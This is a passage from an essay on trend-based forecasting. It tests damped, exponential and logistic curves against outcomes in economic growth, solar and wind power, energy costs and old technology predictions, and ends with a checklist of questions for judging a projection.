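*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, argues more broadly that fast growth tends to fade. They compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next and found only a weak correlation. Output per person grows about 2% a year in the average country, and countries that had grown much faster tended to fall back towards that average. In developing countries, growth often dropped suddenly. Regression to the mean happens because very fast growth usually depends partly on luck or temporary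 conditions, which don't carry over to the next decade. Pritchett and Summers thought forecasters were far too confident in extrapolating the recent growth of China and India.

Regression to the mean can be written as a forecast:

next decade's growth = average + r × (last decade's growth − average)

where r is the correlation between decades. By official figures, Chinese output per person grew nearly 10% a year from 2003 to 2013. With an average of 2% and an r of 0.3, which is within the range that Pritchett and Summers found, the forecast for the following decade is a little over 4%. Actual growth was about 5.6%, so the formula was too low but much closer than extrapolating 10%. Growth in this formula falls back towards the average of a group, whereas in a damped trend it falls towards zero. For an economy the average is the safer target, because economies rarely stop growing for good.

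Solar power is the strongest case against damping. Damping its 38% yearly growth by 0.9 a year from 2009 gives about 230 gigawatts for 2024, a tenth of the actual total, and the forecast never exceeds about 400. A factor of 0.95 gives 600 gigawatts for 2024, and 0.98 gives 1,400. The undamped trend was the closest of the four forecasts, though it was a quarter too high. Way and colleagues put the growth of solar energy output at 44% a year over thirty years, or more than 50,000-fold in total. Damping that rate by 0.9 a year from the start would have limited the forecast to 27-fold growth.

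Damping suits national economies better than solar power because part of a country's fast growth is temporary, while every extra solar panel helped make the next one cheaper, which kept sales growing. Forecasters can look for this difference in advance. Even so, solar growth was not a pure exponential. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to data up to 2015 and compared the resulting forecasts with actual shares of world electricity in 2023.

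| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fit | 5% | 1.5% |
| Jakhmola and colleagues' model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

Jakhmola and colleagues' own model draws on the histories of individual countries, where growth often slows and then picks up again after a change of policy. It simulates thousands of worlds in which countries start at different times, and uses these simulations to estimate how early national growth relates to the eventual world total. The results are impressive, but they benefit from some hindsight because Jakhmola and colleagues kept whichever version of the model performed best for each technology. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) adds that the fastest growth reached by leading countries is a reliable upper bound for the world. Forecasters can use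 this as an outside estimate of how fast growth can get, which is easier to justify than a damping factor taken from a textbook.

### Tests on energy costs

Forecasters have also expected progress in cutting the cost of solar power to slow. Climate researchers compare policies using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and emissions. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied that costs would fall to 77% of their 2010 level, and the most optimistic implied more than 54%, but they fell to about 20%.

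The modellers called these figures projections. Some of the gap comes from assumptions they added to stop solar power from taking over the simulated energy system implausibly fast. They limited how quickly solar could spread and set floors below which its cost could never fall. Real costs have since fallen below many of those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports them. Like a low damping factor, each assumption pushed the projections towards slower progress.

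Way and colleagues instead use Wright's law with a range of error. In tests covering 50 technologies and roughly 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors closely matched the predicted ranges at every horizon. The method did less well on electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, because their cost record is short and volatile. The best evidence is a forecast of 2020 solar costs that other researchers published in 2010 using Wright's law, which came far closer than any projection from the models at the time.

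Jing Meng and colleagues, who had found experts' ranges too narrow, also tested the central forecasts against actual costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021) compared experts' past estimates of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with matching forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. For five of the six, though, both the experts' and the models' forecasts were too high.

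That last result is more evidence against damping, since even the undamped trends were too pessimistic. But five out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the technologies benefited from the same decade of clean-energy policies and no forecast reached more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues say the comparison doesn't prove that models generally beat experts.

### Marchetti's energy mix

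In 1977 Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, published a long-range energy forecast that fit past data unusually well. He studied the shares of world energy that came from wood, coal, oil and gas. If f is the share of one fuel, he found that log(f / (1 − f)) followed a straight line for decades while the fuel was rising, and another while it was declining. A few such lines described more than a century of data. Extending them forward, he projected that coal would keep declining and natural gas would become the main fuel, followed by nuclear power and a future source he named "Solfus", for solar and fusion.

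*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) plots the actual shares up to 2017 on a 1987 version of the chart. Only oil had stayed near its line, until it too drifted away in the last ten years. Coal still supplied more than a quarter of the world's energy. Modis, a long-time advocate of logistic forecasting, concludes that the model is "unquestionably no longer valid".

He also finds that coal and gas had begun to depart from their fitted lines in the mid-1960s, before Marchetti published. The model had fit a hundred years of data well, so its supporters dismissed the gaps as temporary, and researchers at IIASA were still using it unchanged in 2002. They should have given repeated errors in the same direction more weight than the long history, for the same reason that the newest points matter most after a break.

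Modis then fitted new logistic curves to data up to early 2018. He expected American oil output to fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, but the country produced 4.96 billion. He had 95% confidence that his estimate of total oil from fracking was accurate to within 30%. He deliberately left out prices, which he considers too erratic to follow a natural law of growth, although the price of oil strongly affects how much companies drill.

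### Old technology forecasts

Marchetti and Modis at least gave numbers that others could check. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of experts to rate them, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications succeeded, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Computers and communications had long, steady trends in cost and performance, which suggests that extrapolation can help when the trend lasts.

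Muehlhauser (2017) puts the overall success rate of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts at about 45% and tries to work out what rate they had expected. Their statement that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them odds of up to five to one, or 83%. The 100 likelier ones should therefore each have had a probability above 83%, which would make Kahn and Wiener extremely overconfident.

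Muehlhauser looked for similar records in 2019 and found few worth scoring. His review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and few organisations planned to check the results. He found no large study of varied forecasts for ten years or more that avoided these problems. The energy forecasts that Craig and colleagues reviewed can be scored, however, because each gave a number for a quantity the government still measured in 2000.

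A forecast can be close to the actual level and still misjudge the change by a lot. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the predicted rise was 53 parts per million and the actual rise was about 42. The forecaster had overestimated the rise by about a quarter.

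### Combining curves

Because no curve is the most accurate in every case, forecasters often average several. Averaging helps when the curves err in different directions. In Jakhmola and colleagues' test, the exponential was too high and the logistic too low for both wind and solar. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives 8.1% for wind, where the actual share was 7%, and 4.2% for solar, where it was 5.3%. Both averages are closer to the actual share than either curve alone.

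Hindcasts can supply the weights. If curve i has a typical hindcast error of e_i, a common rule is

w_i = (1 / e_i²) / Σ (1 / e_j²)

so that a curve with half the error gets four times the weight. The rule works only if past errors are a good guide to future ones. Suppose a forecaster sets the weights from the wind results and applies them to solar. The logistic had the smaller error for wind, so it gets 77% of the weight, and the combined forecast for solar is 2.4%. That is much worse than the 4.2% from equal weights. A single hindcast can't show which curve is better, and unequal weights are worth using only when they come from many past dates or many similar series.

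Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, had enough data to estimate weights. They studied eight technologies, including solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, in 39 countries. For each one they fitted up to 72 variants, made from six S-curves, three sets of assumptions about growth rates and four window lengths. They weighted the variants by the accuracy of their hindcasts and tested the combination on data from 2017 to 2022. The combination was consistently more accurate than any single variant, and the logistic variants did worst on average.

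But all 72 variants were S-curves, and a weighted average can't correct an error they share. Solar panels, heat pumps and battery cars all tended to end up above the median forecast. In an earlier test on Swiss municipalities, *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* also found that single S-curves tend to level off too low. Using data up to 2022, Zielonka and Trutnevyte forecast that German solar capacity would most likely double by 2050, but it had already grown by about half by the end of 2024.

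The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends combining different methods, such as a trend, a panel of experts and an analysis of what drives the trend. Expert forecasts and fitted trends can still be wrong in the same way, as they were about energy costs. The range around the average should reflect the gap between the separate forecasts, such as 1.5% and 12% for solar power in 2023.

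### Questions to ask about someone else's projection

Most of these checks need only the published chart, its data and a calculator.

| Question | A case where the answer mattered |
|---|---|
| Could someone score it, with a quantity, a date and a probability? | The "reliable weather forecasts" promised for 1972 to 1988 |
| Does the quantity match what the reader cares about? | METR's time horizons, which come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring |
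| How much does the result change with another start date? | The US population in 1960, which came out anywhere from 255 to 391 million |
| Do the newest points still follow the curve? | Coal's share of world energy, which left Marchetti's line before he published |
| Is the growth rate right, as well as the level? | The doomsday curve, whose growth rate was wrong two decades before its population was |
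| Where does the ceiling or the slowdown come from? | Pearl and Reed's limit of 197 million Americans, which came from the fitted curve |
| Does the range allow for other curves and for breaks? | The interval of 130 to 142 million for the 1910 census, which counted 92 million |
| Does the result depend on a small gap between two large growth rates? | Data-centre electricity in 2030, where the total ran from 190 to 6,000 terawatt-hours |
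| What would the curve imply a few years further on? | The AI training runs of 2018, which would have cost over $1 trillion by 2023 |
| How did the same method do on past dates, against a simple baseline? | The 2,905 solar cost projections, all of which expected much slower progress than the actual 15% a year |
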